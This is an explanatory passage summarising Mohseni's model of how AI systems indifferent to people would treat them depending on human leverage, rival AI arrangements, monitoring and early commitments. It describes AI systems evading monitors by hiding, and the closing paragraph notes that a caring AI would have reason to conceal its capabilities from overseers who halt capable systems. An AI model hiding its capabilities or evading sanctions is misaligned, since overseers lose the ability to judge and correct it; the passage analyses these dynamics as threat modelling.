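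In Mohseni's model, an AI that does not care about people will leave them as well off as before only if they have enough leverage. Suppose people need 10% of all resources to stay as well off. If the AI would lose 30% of its output without them, it does better by giving them that 10% than by doing without them, though it may bargain for less. If it would lose only 5%, it has no reason to give them 10%. If people could also destroy 8% of its output, it would stand to lose 13%, and their leverage would be enough. But if the AI became ten times as productive and people could do no more damage than before, that 8% would shrink to 0.8%, and their leverage would again be too small.

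The argument depends on human leverage falling as AI becomes more capable, which Mohseni assumes but does not prove. New kinds of work could keep AI dependent on people. Mohseni also accepts part of Barnett's objection that an AI that no longer needs people has less reason to harm them. If the AI also has no use for anything people own, the mutual benefit ends but people lose nothing. They are worse off only if the AI wants their resources, as a system with insatiable goals would.

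How the AI systems treat one another affects what people can bargain with:

- **Mutual exploitation.** Rival systems might compete for human help, but in Mohseni's model this cannot raise people's share above the fraction of output that AI would lose without them.
- **Mutual deterrence.** People would have more leverage if they controlled the weapons meant for retaliation, though they would also live among the targets.
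- **A non-exploitation agreement.** The members would no longer need help against one another. People would have protection only if they, or systems that served them, were members.

Leverage also doesn't necessarily benefit everyone. If several groups of people can supply the same thing, an AI can make them compete until each gets no more than it would have without an agreement. Control over advanced chips might therefore protect only the few people who have it.

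Without leverage, people depend on AI systems that care about them, and competition could eliminate such systems. Suppose these systems leave 10% of their resources to people while others keep everything, and that systems spread faster the more they keep. Mohseni finds that the caring systems survive only if the others expect to lose more than 10% to sanctions. If monitors catch half of the others and confiscate 30% of their resources, the expected loss is 15%, which is enough. If the others learn to hide and monitors catch only 30% of them, the expected loss falls to 9%, which is too little.

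People who foresee losing their leverage are in B's position in the example of shifting power. They may stop AI development while they still can, even if both sides would gain from continuing on fair terms. A binding promise about how the gains are later divided would prevent this loss, but people would have to obtain it early, because a later promise would reflect the AI's greater bargaining power. They also have to know how capable the AI is, but if they halt every system that seems too capable, even a system that cares about them has a reason to hide what it can do.
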